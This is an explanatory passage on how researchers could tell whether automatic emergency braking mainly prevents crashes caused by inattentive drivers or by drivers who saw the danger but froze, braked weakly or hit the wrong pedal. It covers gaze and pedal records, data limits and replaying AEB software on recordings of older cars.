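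Suppose there would be 1,000 rear-end crashes without automatic emergency braking (AEB). In 700 of them the driver is looking away, and in the other 300 the driver sees the danger but freezes, brakes too gently or presses the wrong pedal. AEB would halve the number of crashes if it prevented 450 of the first group and 50 of the second, or if it prevented 250 of each. But poor responses to a danger the driver had seen would account for a tenth of the prevented crashes in the first case and half in the second.

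To separate them, researchers would need synchronized records of where the driver was looking, what the driver did with the pedals and steering wheel, and when the danger first became visible. They could then calculate the time to the driver's first response.

| What the records show | Likely failure | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The driver looks away until the machine acts | Inattention | The driver had seen the danger earlier and misjudged it |
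| The driver looks towards the danger but does nothing for an unusually long time | Freezing or hesitation | The driver has not recognised the danger, or expects it to clear |
| The driver responds promptly but brakes gently | Weak braking | The driver judges that gentle braking is enough |
| The driver looks towards the danger and presses the accelerator hard | Wrong pedal | The driver is trying to get clear |

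Event data recorders store pedal positions but not gaze. Video of everyday driving can capture both, but it contains few serious crashes. PARTS is considering adding telematics, data that cars transmit while driving, which might supply some of the missing data if it includes near misses as well as crashes.

Once AEB brakes, researchers also cannot observe whether the driver would have responded a moment later. They could instead run the AEB software on recordings of emergencies in older cars without it, to find out when it would have acted. That would show which drivers were already braking at that moment and which were still doing nothing.

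Even with complete records of gaze and pedal use, researchers could not tell whether a driver hesitated out of fright or because the scene was ambiguous, as it was on the middle path in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues. To attribute the delay to stress, they would need to measure bodily arousal before the driver responded, because arousal measured later could be a result of the failing response. They would also need to compare drivers who faced equally difficult scenes but were alarmed by them to different degrees.

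The answer matters more for deciding what else might work than for deciding whether AEB is worthwhile. If most of the drivers AEB saves were looking away, an earlier warning might save many of them while leaving them in control, but it would do little for drivers who had seen the danger and frozen.
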